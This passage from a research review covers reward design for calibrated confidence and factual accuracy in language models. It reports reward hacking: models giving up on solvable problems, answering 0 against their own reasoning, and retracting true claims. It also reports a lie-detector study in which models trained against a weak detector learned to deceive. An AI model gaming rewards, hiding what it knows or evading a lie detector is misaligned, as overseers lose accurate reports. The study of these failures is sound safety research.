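| Logarithmic only | ln q | ln(1 − q) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier only | −(1 − q)² | −q² | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and logarithmic | 1 + ln q | ln(1 − q) | 0.0% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
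| Correctness and double Brier | 1 − 2(1 − q)² | −2q² | 0.0% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 1 − (1 − q)² | −q² | 51.1% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |

Rewarding calibration alone lowered the model's accuracy, because an answer that is certain to be wrong gets the highest possible score if the model gives it zero confidence. With the double Brier penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on the easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on the hard ones, so it gave up mainly on questions it was least likely to get right. Late in training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On DeepMath, the model could have solved about half of the problems it abandoned, so honest caution doesn't explain why it gave up on them.

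The theory identifies when giving up earns a higher reward, but it doesn't predict whether a model will learn to give up in a particular training run. On the hard problems in another mathematics set, the double Brier penalty barely reduced accuracy (32.3% to 31.9%), even though giving up should have earned a higher reward on many of them. A reward that meets all three conditions can also train a model poorly. With one such reward, accuracy reached only 33.1% on the easy DeepMath problems.

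Rewards that meet the conditions can differ in which errors they penalize most. RLCR's reward penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally, by (q − p)². Tan and colleagues built rewards that penalize one more than the other, and models trained on them mostly shifted toward the error with the smaller penalty, as expected. A developer could use such a reward to make a medical model slightly underconfident, for example.

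Their analysis also connects these rewards to the abstention thresholds of Kalai and colleagues, who penalize a wrong answer by t/(1 − t) at threshold t. If a model took one quiz under this scoring for every threshold, stating a confidence of q would mean answering the quizzes with thresholds below q and abstaining from the rest. When each quiz has a weight of 2(1 − t), the total is 2q − q², or 1 − (1 − q)², for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. These totals match RLCR's reward, which is therefore a weighted average of the quiz scores over all the thresholds a user might choose.

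### Probabilities for several answers

A single probability leaves out much of what a model believes. If its output is "Canberra, 60%", the reader can't tell whether the other 40% is mostly on Sydney or spread over a dozen cities. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended RLCR to lists of answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers on the list minus the average squared error of the confidences. In one medical example, the model listed tuberculosis at 0.40 and pneumonia and bronchitis at 0.30 each.

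They trained Qwen3-8B on 25,000 medical cases and compared its lists of three diagnoses with three separate attempts by a model trained with ordinary RLCR. The lists contained more correct diagnoses on average (0.77 against 0.65) and used 510 tokens, the units of text a model processes, instead of 1,378. They also gave a wider view of the model's beliefs, but the first diagnosis on the list was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the ordinary RLCR model's single answer.

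### How earlier training affects calibration

The worry that post-training damages calibration goes back at least to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions and compared the probabilities it assigned to the answers with how often those answers were right. The pre-trained model was highly calibrated, but post-training made its calibration significantly worse.

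Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the finding to free-text answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They estimated confidence by sampling repeatedly and grouping answers with the same meaning. They tested models from several families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Pre-trained models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not reliably so when they reasoned at length first. Post-trained models were not reliably well calibrated either.

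Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on the pre-training objective. Suppose a model gives its top answers a probability of 70%, but they are right only 60% of the time. It would predict its training text better if it lowered the probability of those answers, so pre-training should remove the gap, provided the model can predict in advance how likely it is to give each answer. Long reasoning breaks this condition because the model can't predict its conclusion when it starts writing. The researchers prove parts of this argument and support the rest with experiments.

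The post-training method also affects calibration. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), models trained with direct preference optimisation had the worst calibration of those compared, and further fine-tuning aimed at calibration reduced the error.

These findings concern probabilities inferred from a model's outputs, which can differ from the confidence it states. The pre-trained Qwen model in the RLCR experiment had a calibration error of 0.53 when it had to state its confidence on HotpotQA. Conversely, Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained on human feedback often stated confidences that were better calibrated than their word probabilities. So post-training doesn't have to harm calibration, but a reward for correctness alone provides no incentive to preserve it.

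### What the reward leaves out

A calibration reward needs a truth label for every answer it scores, so the checker's errors affect the confidence a model learns to state. If the checker flips one verdict in ten at random, a model that is certain of its answer gets the highest expected reward by stating 90% confidence. Suppose the model is 90% sure that the earlier answer key lists Sydney as Australia's capital. Answering "Sydney" with 0.9 confidence has an expected reward of 0.81, compared with 0.01 for answering "Canberra" with 0.1 confidence. The model would appear perfectly calibrated when tested against the same key.

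Even a correct answer key can produce wrong labels if the method for comparing the model's answers with it is crude. Damani and colleagues required an exact match on HotpotQA, so a right answer in different words counted as wrong. Bani-Harouni and colleagues accepted trivia answers that shared enough words with the key, which could have marked some wrong answers as correct. In both cases the model was learning to estimate its chance of passing the comparison. Tan and colleagues list such errors among the limitations of their work.

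A calibrated model can also know very little, or be unable to tell its good answers from its bad ones. The reward can't supply knowledge the model hasn't learned in training, but it does favour a model that can tell good answers from bad, because the average reward for honest reports is the average of p², which equals the square of the model's accuracy plus the variance of p. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% earns 0.25 per question. A model that is also right half the time, but is certain which answers are right, earns 0.5.

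The reward also depends only on the answer and the confidence number. A model could state a doubtful diagnosis as if it were certain and add "confidence: 0.4" at the end without reducing its reward. To convey the doubt to readers who skip the number, a developer would have to train the wording as well.

### Whether models act on the confidence they state

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a correct answer would earn 1 point, abstaining would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose up to 100 points. At a penalty of 10, answering makes sense only above 91% confidence, and at 100 only above 99%. The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. Telling them to use their stated confidence to decide whether to answer made no real difference.

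The researchers then applied the rule for the models by discarding each answer whose stated confidence was too low. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this raised GPT-5-mini's score from −0.54 to −0.09 after adjustment for the size of the penalty. All ten models improved, so their stated confidence contained useful information they had not acted on. But none scored above 0, the score for abstaining every time. Their calibration errors on this test ranged from 0.47 to 0.85, so much of the remaining loss came from stated confidence that was too high.

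Other experiments do find a link between stated confidence and behaviour. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), four models' stated confidence helped predict when they would abstain, even after controlling for a separately calibrated measure. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) concludes that stated confidence reflects a model's readiness to commit to an answer more closely than it reflects whether the answer is true. These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, because a model may abstain more often on questions where it states low confidence and still fail to raise its threshold for answering when errors are penalised more heavily.

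Calibration training and abstention training are therefore separate tasks for a developer. The simplest way to combine them is to have ordinary software compare the model's stated confidence with the threshold and determine whether the model answers.

Low calibration error doesn't show that a model will be honest under pressure either. In the experiments above, the model had no outside reason to mislead, such as an instruction to promote a product, so the results don't show whether it would report its confidence honestly if it had one.

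### How many labels calibration needs

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes a way to do most of the training without truth labels. The researchers argue that labels normally do two jobs at once, teaching a model to express its confidence and correcting that confidence where it is wrong. Their method, EliCal, separates these jobs:

1. The model answers each of about 560,000 questions 20 times at random and once with its most probable wording. The share of random answers that agree with the other one is its self-agreement. A small added component learns to predict this share from the question alone.
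2. The same component trains on 1,000 questions with answer keys, now predicting the share of the model's answers that are correct.

EliCal uses supervised training with a squared-error penalty rather than a reward. The original model stays frozen, so its answers don't change, and the added component outputs the confidence as a number instead of as words in the response. The table gives AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over five datasets like those in training and five others.

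| Source of the confidence | Questions with truth labels | Familiar datasets | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-agreement, measured directly | 0 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Predicted self-agreement | 0 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Labels only | 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Self-agreement, then labels | 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Labels only | about 560,000 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

With 1,000 labelled questions, EliCal got about 98% of the AUROC that training on all 560,000 achieved. That figure slightly overstates its performance because guessing already scores 0.5. EliCal got about 95% of the improvement over guessing that training on all the labels achieved, with less than 0.2% of the labels. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test unlike the training questions, EliCal did better than training on labels alone, even when both used all the labels.

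The labels mattered most where self-agreement was a poor predictor of correctness. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require several steps, self-agreement had an AUROC of only 0.55, so how often the model repeated an answer barely predicted whether it was right. With the 1,000 labelled questions, drawn from all five training datasets, the AUROC rose to 0.82.

A small labelled set also makes accurate labels practical, because experts could check 1,000 answer keys by hand but not half a million. Those 1,000 questions still have to show where the model is confidently wrong, and in these experiments they came from the same datasets as the unlabelled questions. It is less clear how well the correction would carry over to subjects where nobody can supply reliable labels.

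## Rewarding claims the model repeats consistently

Developers can also use self-agreement to reward the answers themselves. This reward needs no truth labels, so they can use it on subjects that no reference work covers. It helps only if the claims a model repeats tend to be true.

### One claim scored in two ways

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared this reward with a fact-checking reward. The models are small and old by current standards, but the two arms of the experiment differ only in how they score claims.

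Llama 1 7B generated ten short biographies of each of 296 people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. Each arm scored all the responses and paired those to the same prompt, so the ten biographies of one person gave up to 45 pairs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trained a model to prefer the higher-scoring response in each pair.

One biography in the paper correctly gives Paris as the birthplace of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. The two arms score this claim as follows:

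| Step | Fact-checked arm (FActScore) | Self-confidence arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-3.5 extracts the claim that Ma was born in Paris | The same |
| 2 | A program retrieves text from Wikipedia | GPT-3.5 turns the claim into a question, such as "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?" |
| 3 | A checker model decides whether the text supports the claim | Llama 1 answers the question 20 times, and a program groups matching answers |
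| 4 | The claim scores 1 if the text supports it and 0 otherwise | The claim scores the share of answers in the largest group, or 0.7 if 14 of the 20 say Paris |
| 5 | The biography's score is the average over its claims | The same |

The wording of the question affects the score. If GPT-3.5 generated the question "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", half the answers might be "the cello" and half "basketball", and the score would be low because the question was ambiguous.

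A less obvious weakness of the self-confidence score is that it doesn't depend on whether the claim matches the largest group of answers. The same biography wrongly calls Ma a flautist. If 19 of 20 answers to "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" are "the cello", the false claim still scores 0.95. The reward therefore favours biographies that cover topics on which the model answers consistently, and it favours true claims only indirectly.

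### What each arm changed

The table gives the average number of claims per answer. The starting models had already trained on the sampled answers by ordinary fine-tuning.

| Model and training | Biographies: correct | Biographies: incorrect | Medical: correct | Medical: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, starting model | 12.19 | 5.19 | 11.75 | 6.75 |
| Llama 2, fact-checked | 17.06 | 2.00 | 12.53 | 3.47 |
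| Llama 2, self-confidence | 11.31 | 2.06 | 11.41 | 4.80 |
| Llama 1, starting model | 13.78 | 12.16 | 10.75 | 6.31 |
| Llama 1, fact-checked | 14.81 | 3.75 | 10.88 | 4.50 |
| Llama 1, self-confidence | 10.59 | 2.94 | 12.31 | 6.88 |

Fact-checked training and self-confidence training each removed about 60% of the errors in Llama 2's biographies. Fact-checked training also added almost five correct claims per biography, while self-confidence training removed about one. On medical questions, Llama 1 wrote more after self-confidence training and made more errors than the starting model. Its precision rose only from 63.0% to 64.2%.

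The two arms had closer results when Tian and colleagues started from Llama 2 Chat, a version already trained on human preferences. Errors per biography fell from 6.41 to 4.06 with fact-checking and to 4.84 with self-confidence, and the number of correct claims rose slightly in both arms. Medical errors again rose slightly in the self-confidence arm, from 5.50 to 5.69.

All these counts come from FActScore, which also supplied the training scores for the fact-checked arm. That arm could have gained partly by learning to write claims that FActScore tends to mark as correct, so the table may exaggerate its lead. Tian and colleagues also had people check answers from Llama 1, and found that fact-checked training raised precision from 58.2% to 84.6% in biographies and from 66.2% to 83.8% on medical questions. The human check did not include the self-confidence arm, so it confirms that fact-checked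 training improved precision but not the size of its lead over self-confidence training.

The Llama 2 results also don't test whether a model benefits from learning from the agreement among its own answers. Llama 1 supplied the 20 answers in every experiment, so Llama 2 was learning from an older model's confidence.

### Checking what the model repeats before training

A developer can combine the two kinds of score by checking the model's claims once, before reinforcement learning begins. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, do this in four steps:

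1. The pre-trained model answers each question eight times.
2. A smaller model extracts the claims from these answers.
3. A checker compares each claim with ten documents from Wikipedia and labels it supported, refuted or undecided.
4. The supported claims, without duplicates and minor points, become a checklist for that question. The supported and refuted claims also train a truthfulness model, which can then score new claims without a search.

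The main part of the reward is ¼ × recall + ¼ × precision + ½ × truthfulness. Recall is the share of checklist items that the answer states correctly. Precision is the same share, but counting only the items that the answer either states or contradicts. Truthfulness is the truthfulness model's average score for all the claims in the answer. Suppose an answer states six of ten checklist items, contradicts two and omits two, and its claims have an average truthfulness score of 0.8. Its reward is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.8, or about 0.74, before smaller adjustments for style, format and length.

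Every item on the checklist is a claim the model has already made at least once, so the checklist doesn't push the model to state facts it has no grounds for. It also discourages the model from leaving out facts it knows, because omissions lower recall. The table compares rewards for Qwen2.5 14B. Recall on LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers, is the number of supported claims divided by 64. The win rate is how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

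| Reward | FActScore precision | LongFact recall | LongFact precision | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 46.8% | 61.4% | 68.5% | – |
| FActScore | 54.8% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 54.7% |
| The model's own judgement of its claims | 52.0% | 23.2% | 71.8% | 8.6% |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 72.9% | 67.2% | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness model only | 69.6% | 63.3% | 79.3% | 36.8% |
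| Checklist and truthfulness model | 61.2% | 77.6% | 70.4% | 94.6% |

Relying on the model's own judgement made its answers far less complete. The truthfulness model alone gave the most precise answers, but the judge usually preferred the original model's. Combining the truthfulness model with the checklist improved both precision and recall, although the balance between them depends on the starting model. When Li and colleagues started from a reasoning model instead, a FActScore reward led to slightly higher FActScore precision than their own reward (57.6% against 55.7%) but much lower recall on LongFact (40.6% against 66.8%).

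After about 20 hours of preparation, the method scored an answer in about 2 seconds, compared with 10.6 for FActScore. It still depends on truth labels but collects them all in advance. Using Wikipedia can remove a misconception that the model repeats, but only if Wikipedia covers the subject accurately. Li and colleagues acknowledge that using the original model's knowledge as a guide to truth could reinforce its mistakes.

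### Teaching the model which of its steps to trust

Repetition is one way to estimate what a model knows. Another is to train the model to make the estimate itself, as Luo and colleagues do with calibration-aware generation, a method for marking reasoning steps as reliable or unreliable. To create the training examples, they mark each step by whether its share of supported claims meets a cutoff. GPT-5 then rewrites the original answer, keeping what the reliable steps support and removing or softening the rest. The model learns from these examples by supervised fine-tuning.

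In a check of 1,000 examples, the rewriting raised average precision from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the rewritten answers contained only information from the original reasoning and answer. The improvement therefore came mostly from selecting claims rather than from GPT-5's own knowledge.

The method outperformed both fact-checking rewards on every model compared. On the score that combines precision with the number of supported claims, it raised Qwen3 14B from 67.5 to 73.1, compared with 69.2 for the VeriScore reward and 68.5 for the binary reward. A second stage trained smaller models to match a larger model's predictions on text the smaller models had written. The first stage had raised Qwen3 4B from 60.6 to 63.2, and the second raised it to 66.1.

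Both parts of the method contributed. Qwen3 14B scored 54.7 on biographies with the full method, 48.1 without the marks, and 46.5 when it learned the marks but kept the original answers. The Qwen models' final answers became 56–63% shorter, and their reasoning at most 13% shorter. VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the test scores, so the results have the same weakness as the fact-checked arm in the 2023 experiment.

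### Using the majority answer as an answer key

For questions with short answers, self-agreement gives a simpler reward. The model answers a question several times, and each answer earns 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) gives the rationale that the majority answer is right more often than a single answer, so training the model to give the majority answer should make it more accurate. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model trains this way on the unlabelled questions it has to answer.

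Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia eight times and answers "Sydney" five times and "Canberra" three times. The reward treats "Sydney" as correct because it is the most common answer. With GRPO's usual formula, each "Sydney" has an advantage of about +0.8 and each "Canberra" about −1.3. Once seven of the eight answers are "Sydney", the single "Canberra" has an advantage of about −2.6, so the penalty for the right answer grows as the model becomes more consistent. *JURY-RL* (2026) proves that this happens in general. When all eight answers are "Sydney", they all earn full reward, so the question no longer pushes the model toward or away from any answer.

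The training also changes what self-agreement indicates. Naming Sydney in 60% of answers suggests some doubt, but after training the model may name Sydney every time without having seen any new evidence. A developer who treats repetition as confidence would conclude that the model had become certain. Tian and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling from a fixed model.

Taking more samples does not fix a majority vote when the model favors a wrong answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish errors caused by a small sample from errors in the model's underlying preference. If there are two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time, a majority vote of five samples picks the right answer 32% of the time, and a vote of 101 about 2% of the time. Without outside information,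 it is generally impossible to tell whether a confident majority is right.

### How often models agree on something false

Resampling doesn't expose some errors because the model keeps repeating them. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a model's most probable answer a self-consistent error if it is wrong and 15 randomly sampled answers all mean the same thing. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

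Measures of agreement cannot catch these errors. A standard one groups answers by meaning and calculates how spread out they are. It separated Llama 3.1 8B's inconsistent errors on science questions from its correct answers with an AUROC of 0.88, but for self-consistent errors the AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual mathematics problems during majority-vote training. Across three models and two test sets, the models learned to solve only 0.7% of problems that they had been unable to solve, while 21.6% were solvable at first but answered less accurately after training. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, this decline affected 53.8% of problems for Llama 3.2 3B but only 0.8% for Qwen3 4B.

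Llama 3.2 3B's average accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, even though training made the model worse on some problems. Lin and colleagues attribute the improvement to greater consistency on problems it could already solve. On the problems it ended up getting wrong, the correct answer received about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none by the end.

A model's answers can also come to agree with each other regardless of the question. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a Qwen2.5 3B model trained with majority votes on science questions learned to give 0 as its final answer to every question. In one case, the model correctly calculated a mass of sugar as 68.4 grams in its reasoning, then answered 0 and received full reward. A reward based on truth labels would have penalised this answer. The majority-vote reward instead trained the model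 to contradict its own reasoning, which is more like concealing the right answer than not knowing it.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that performance rose and then fell under every type of reward based only on the model's own outputs. These rewards strengthen what the model already prefers, so they help only where its confidence matches correctness. The timing of the collapse depended mainly on the initial model, not on the method or settings. Small datasets prevented collapse, even when the model's most common initial answer to every question was wrong.

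### Why wrong votes can still help

Some evidence supports training on majority votes. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that a training step combines the signals from hundreds of questions. If the wrong votes are wrong for unrelated reasons, their effects largely cancel, while the effects of correct votes share a direction and add up. For five models working on mathematics, the average update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the one from correct labels, within the margin of error.

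In this account, the effect of errors depends on whether they resemble one another. When Wilson and colleagues flipped about 30% of the correct labels at random, the direction of the average update stayed the same. When they instead chose 20% of the labels by a shared rule based on answer length, the update's cosine similarity to the correct one fell to 0.29 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). At 31%, it was slightly negative.

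They then trained Qwen3 4B with each kind of label and tested it on MATH-500. Majority-vote labels raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 points, almost as much as the 26.2 points from correct labels. But they raised the accuracy of the majority among 64 answers only from 74.7% to 77.2%, while correct labels raised it to 84.5%. Majority-vote training thus mostly made single answers match the answer the model would already have chosen by vote. It also corrected some majorities, including 13 of the 66 wrong ones on the hardest problems, about three times as many as resampling alone would have changed.

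This is more encouraging than the 0.7% in Lin and colleagues' results, and the training data may explain part of the difference. Lin and colleagues trained repeatedly on a fixed set of test problems, so a wrong vote could reinforce itself. Wilson and colleagues trained on problems from a pool of 29,000 and tested the model on different ones.

Errors in mathematics are often specific to one problem, but a popular misconception can affect answers to many factual questions in the same way. Wilson and colleagues expect majority votes to fail on these factual questions, although they did not test this.

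### Safeguards and what they can correct

Some safeguards use only the votes. TTRL-Guard, a method from Lin and colleagues, tracks how often the majority answer to a problem changes, because the changes stop when the model settles on an answer. It reduces the reward while the majority is unstable, gives a small reward to other answers with at least a quarter of the votes, and often skips problems on which a disputed majority has become fixed. It reduced the share of problems on which Llama 3.2 3B got worse, from 60.2% to 28.0%. Compared with ordinary majority voting, it raised average accuracy on four test sets from 24.1% to 29.2% for that model and from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5 7B. The method can preserve a correct minority answer, but it cannot identify which answer is correct.

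Wang and colleagues make training more cautious on questions with divided votes, and their method matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. It addresses errors from small samples but doesn't correct confident wrong majorities. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares votes on the original question with votes on a reworded version. This kept the accuracy of the votes stable in runs where ordinary voting became much less accurate. Rewording should expose a semantic illusion, but it won't catch a misconception that the model repeats under every wording.

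Other safeguards restore an outside check. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder, and it uses external tools to reweight the votes. JURY-RL uses the vote to choose an answer but gives the reward only if a formal proof confirms that answer. Both methods suit mathematics and programming better than biographies. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) addresses factual errors within longer reasoning. It compares each step with the model's other attempts, weighting each attempt by the reward for its final answer. This method is meant for cases where the model can state a fact correctly but gets it wrong in context, so its other attempts can supply the correction.

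A small set of truth labels can also help. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines labelled and unlabelled questions and uses the labelled ones to judge which majority answers to trust. With only 10% of the labels, some of its configurations did better than full supervision on standard reasoning tests. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent, also recommends keeping a reward based on true answers, because a model rewarded only for consistency could succeed trivially, for example by always answering 0.

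Where there are no labels, a second model can provide a partial check. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 14B repeated the same error across samples, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made that error too on only 9.6% of the questions. Comparing the two models' answers would expose many errors that resampling either one would miss. It would still miss the errors they share, which may include popular misconceptions that both learned from similar training text.

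## Rewards based on probes of the model's activations

Self-agreement is a poor guide to belief when training changes a model's answers but not the reasoning behind them, as with the model that correctly calculated a mass of sugar and then answered 0. A probe reads the model's activations instead. If it reads them correctly, a reward based on it can favour statements that match what the model represents as true. The probe also needs only one pass through a model, rather than a web search or 20 repeated answers.

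A model's activations can hold information that the model does not put into words. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, had Gemma 3 12B make 256 attempts to correct or withdraw each of its own false claims. A single attempt succeeded 17% of the time. Using Gemma's written ratings to choose among the 256 attempts raised the success rate to 22%, and using probes on its activations raised it to 34%. But the probes were trained on several hundred thousand graded examples, while the written ratings used none, so part of the probes' advantage may come from the labels rather than from Gemma's beliefs.

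### What the labels teach a probe to read

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that the truth labels used to fit a probe record what people know, which may differ from what the model knows. A person can check a map and label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as false, but a model that has never read about Bissau may have no belief about the statement. A probe with only two labels still classifies it as true or false.

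Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added a third label, "neither", for statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They tested 16 models and found that the signal for these statements differed from the signals for true and false ones. Common two-label probes transferred poorly to new data and sometimes did worse than asking the model. This is a problem for a reward meant to reduce hallucination, because many hallucinations concern subjects the model knows nothing about.

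Even correct labels can leave it unclear what a probe measures. In a game from *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe fitted only on those conversations could be measuring either one.

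One version of Gemma 2 9B lied to rivals every time. On its conversations with rivals, a probe fitted on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006, so it ranked the true bits almost perfectly backwards. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, which shows that the true bit could still be read from the activations. The second probe had about twice as many examples, so the mixture may not explain the whole improvement. A reward for agreeing with the first probe would have favoured the model's lies to rivals, because that probe was in effect tracking the answer the game called for.

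### Training a model to take back false claims

Prasad and colleagues used probes to reward Gemma for dealing with its own hallucinations. Their method has four steps:

1. A probe locates the checkable claims in a long answer, such as names, dates and citations.
2. A second probe estimates the probability that each claim is a hallucination. Claims that score 0.7 or more go to the next step.
3. In a separate conversation, the model decides whether to keep, retract or correct the claim, and writes a short passage that does so. It makes 32 attempts per claim.
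4. One of two further probes scores each attempt. For a correction, it estimates the probability that the passage fixed the error. For a retraction, it estimates the probability that the passage withdrew the right thing.

All four probes were trained on labels from another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini extracted about 5 million claims from 77,000 answers and checked each claim twice with a web search. It found that 65.5% were supported and 22.9% were unsupported, and the rest lacked enough information or got conflicting verdicts. It then graded the original Gemma's attempts to deal with the unsupported claims. Only 14.7% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69.4% of the retractions were right.

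The method therefore still depends on a fact-checker, but uses it to build the probes rather than to score answers during training. The probes predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations, so they can also learn Gemini's mistakes.

In training, an unreadable passage gets a reward of −0.2, while a vague passage or one that keeps the claim gets 0. A correction gets its probe score, limited to the range from 0.1 to 0.95. A retraction's score is limited to the same range and then multiplied by 0.65, because retracting is easier. For example, a retraction with a score of 0.9 gets 0.585, so a correction gets a higher reward only if its score is above 0.585. A variable deduction from the retraction scores also steers the model towards 60% corrections and 40% retractions.

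### Where the 58% reduction comes from

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. The table breaks down this reduction. Its figures are averages over three training runs, in which the system chose the best of 32 attempts for each flagged claim.

| What the count covers | Unsupported claims per answer | Contribution to the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model, writing without interruption | 15.8 | 10 points |
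| Trained model, with its corrections and retractions placed in the text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| The same, after subtracting the false claims it resolved and adding the true claims it spoiled | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the first 10 points of the gain apply when the trained model writes without the probes. The model made almost as many claims per answer as before training (63.4 compared with 63.6), so this part of the gain did not come from saying less. The largest part of the gain came from the model making fewer false claims in the rest of an answer once it contained a correction.

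Much of this effect needs no training. The original Gemma had about 31% fewer hallucinations when the same probes were used and its own corrections were placed in the text. Reinforcement learning and choosing among 32 attempts added the other 27 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the graded examples reduced hallucinations by 39%, but did not reduce them in uninterrupted writing.

In the final system, the probes caught 56% of the unsupported claims. Of these, the model fixed 22%, correctly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. Most of its successes were admissions that it could not support a claim. In one case it withdrew a citation to a scientific paper, said it was not familiar with the paper and advised the reader to check. This pattern is closer to a gain in honesty than in knowledge, although the experiment did not measure honesty directly.

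The reward has a serious flaw, which is that it trains the model to retract true claims. About one in seven of the claims the probes flagged was true. Before training, Gemma kept 37% of these, but by the end it kept almost none. Keeping a claim earns 0, while any clear, specific retraction earns at least 0.065, so the model gets more reward by retracting a claim even when it is certain the claim is true. If the model still represents the claim as true, training on the false alarm has taught it to conceal a belief. The 58% figure already counts each retracted true claim as an error, so the system still reduces errors on average, but a developer who cares about honesty should also reward justified refusals to retract.

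A mistaken retraction can also disrupt the rest of an answer. In one example, the model correctly explained that a Supreme Court case had involved the seizure of company records, but later wrote that it knew of no such case. It then kept discussing the case while repeatedly retracting what it had just written. Prasad and colleagues saw this kind of disruption in about 3% of answers.

The main practical benefit of probes is their lower cost. Scoring the first 300 training steps with probes cost about $3,818 in computing, while Gemini with web search would have cost at least $344,064, about 90 times as much. This comparison leaves out the cost of the labels needed to build the probes. Grading the 660,000 corrections and retractions in that dataset would cost about $23,000, assuming one search each at the same price of $35 per thousand searches. But a developer pays this once and can reuse the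 probes in later runs.

Gemini also judged the final results. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, which makes gross errors in its judgments less likely but does not rule out subtler ones.

### Paying for lies that a detector misses

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a less favourable situation, in which labellers prefer a lie unless a detector flags it. They built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, the background includes a log showing that an app recommended unsuitable content to children. The company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is that nothing has.

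A lie here means an answer that contradicts the background information. The model has that information in front of it, so a false answer is unlikely to be a sincere mistake, and the truth labels do not depend on a web search. Cundy and Gleave fitted the detector, a simple probe, on 5% of the examples. They then used it to set the value of every other answer:

| Answer | Payment |
|---|---|
| Undetected lie | 2 |
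| Truth | 1 |
| Detected lie | −1 |

The payments determine how often a simulated labeller prefers each answer. An undetected lie beats the truth 73% of the time and a detected one about 12% of the time. (Cundy and Gleave print 5% for detected lies, but their formula gives 12%.)

Suppose the detector catches a share t of lies, known as its sensitivity. The average reward for a lie chosen at random is 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t, which is more than the reward for the truth only if t is below one third. A detector that catches half of all lies therefore makes lying at random worse than telling the truth. But a model does not have to lie at random, and a lie that escapes detection always gets more reward than the truth, so honesty maximizes reward only if no lie can escape.

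Cundy and Gleave trained Llama 3.1 8B on these preferences. The table shows three of the resulting models, each tested on the same 100 questions.

| Training method | Detector sensitivity | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Three conditions determined whether training produced an honest model.

The first was the detector's sensitivity. With GRPO, deception rose sharply to over 85% once sensitivity fell below about 70–75%. This cutoff is more than twice the one-third threshold for random lies. Raising sensitivity from about 68% to 91% increased false alarms from 0.1% to 1% of truthful answers.

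Exploration also affected how often the model deceived. With GRPO, the model tries new answers and can discover which lies are rewarded. DPO, which uses a fixed set of answer pairs, kept deception below 25% at realistic sensitivities, even though its preferences came from the same detector and rewards.

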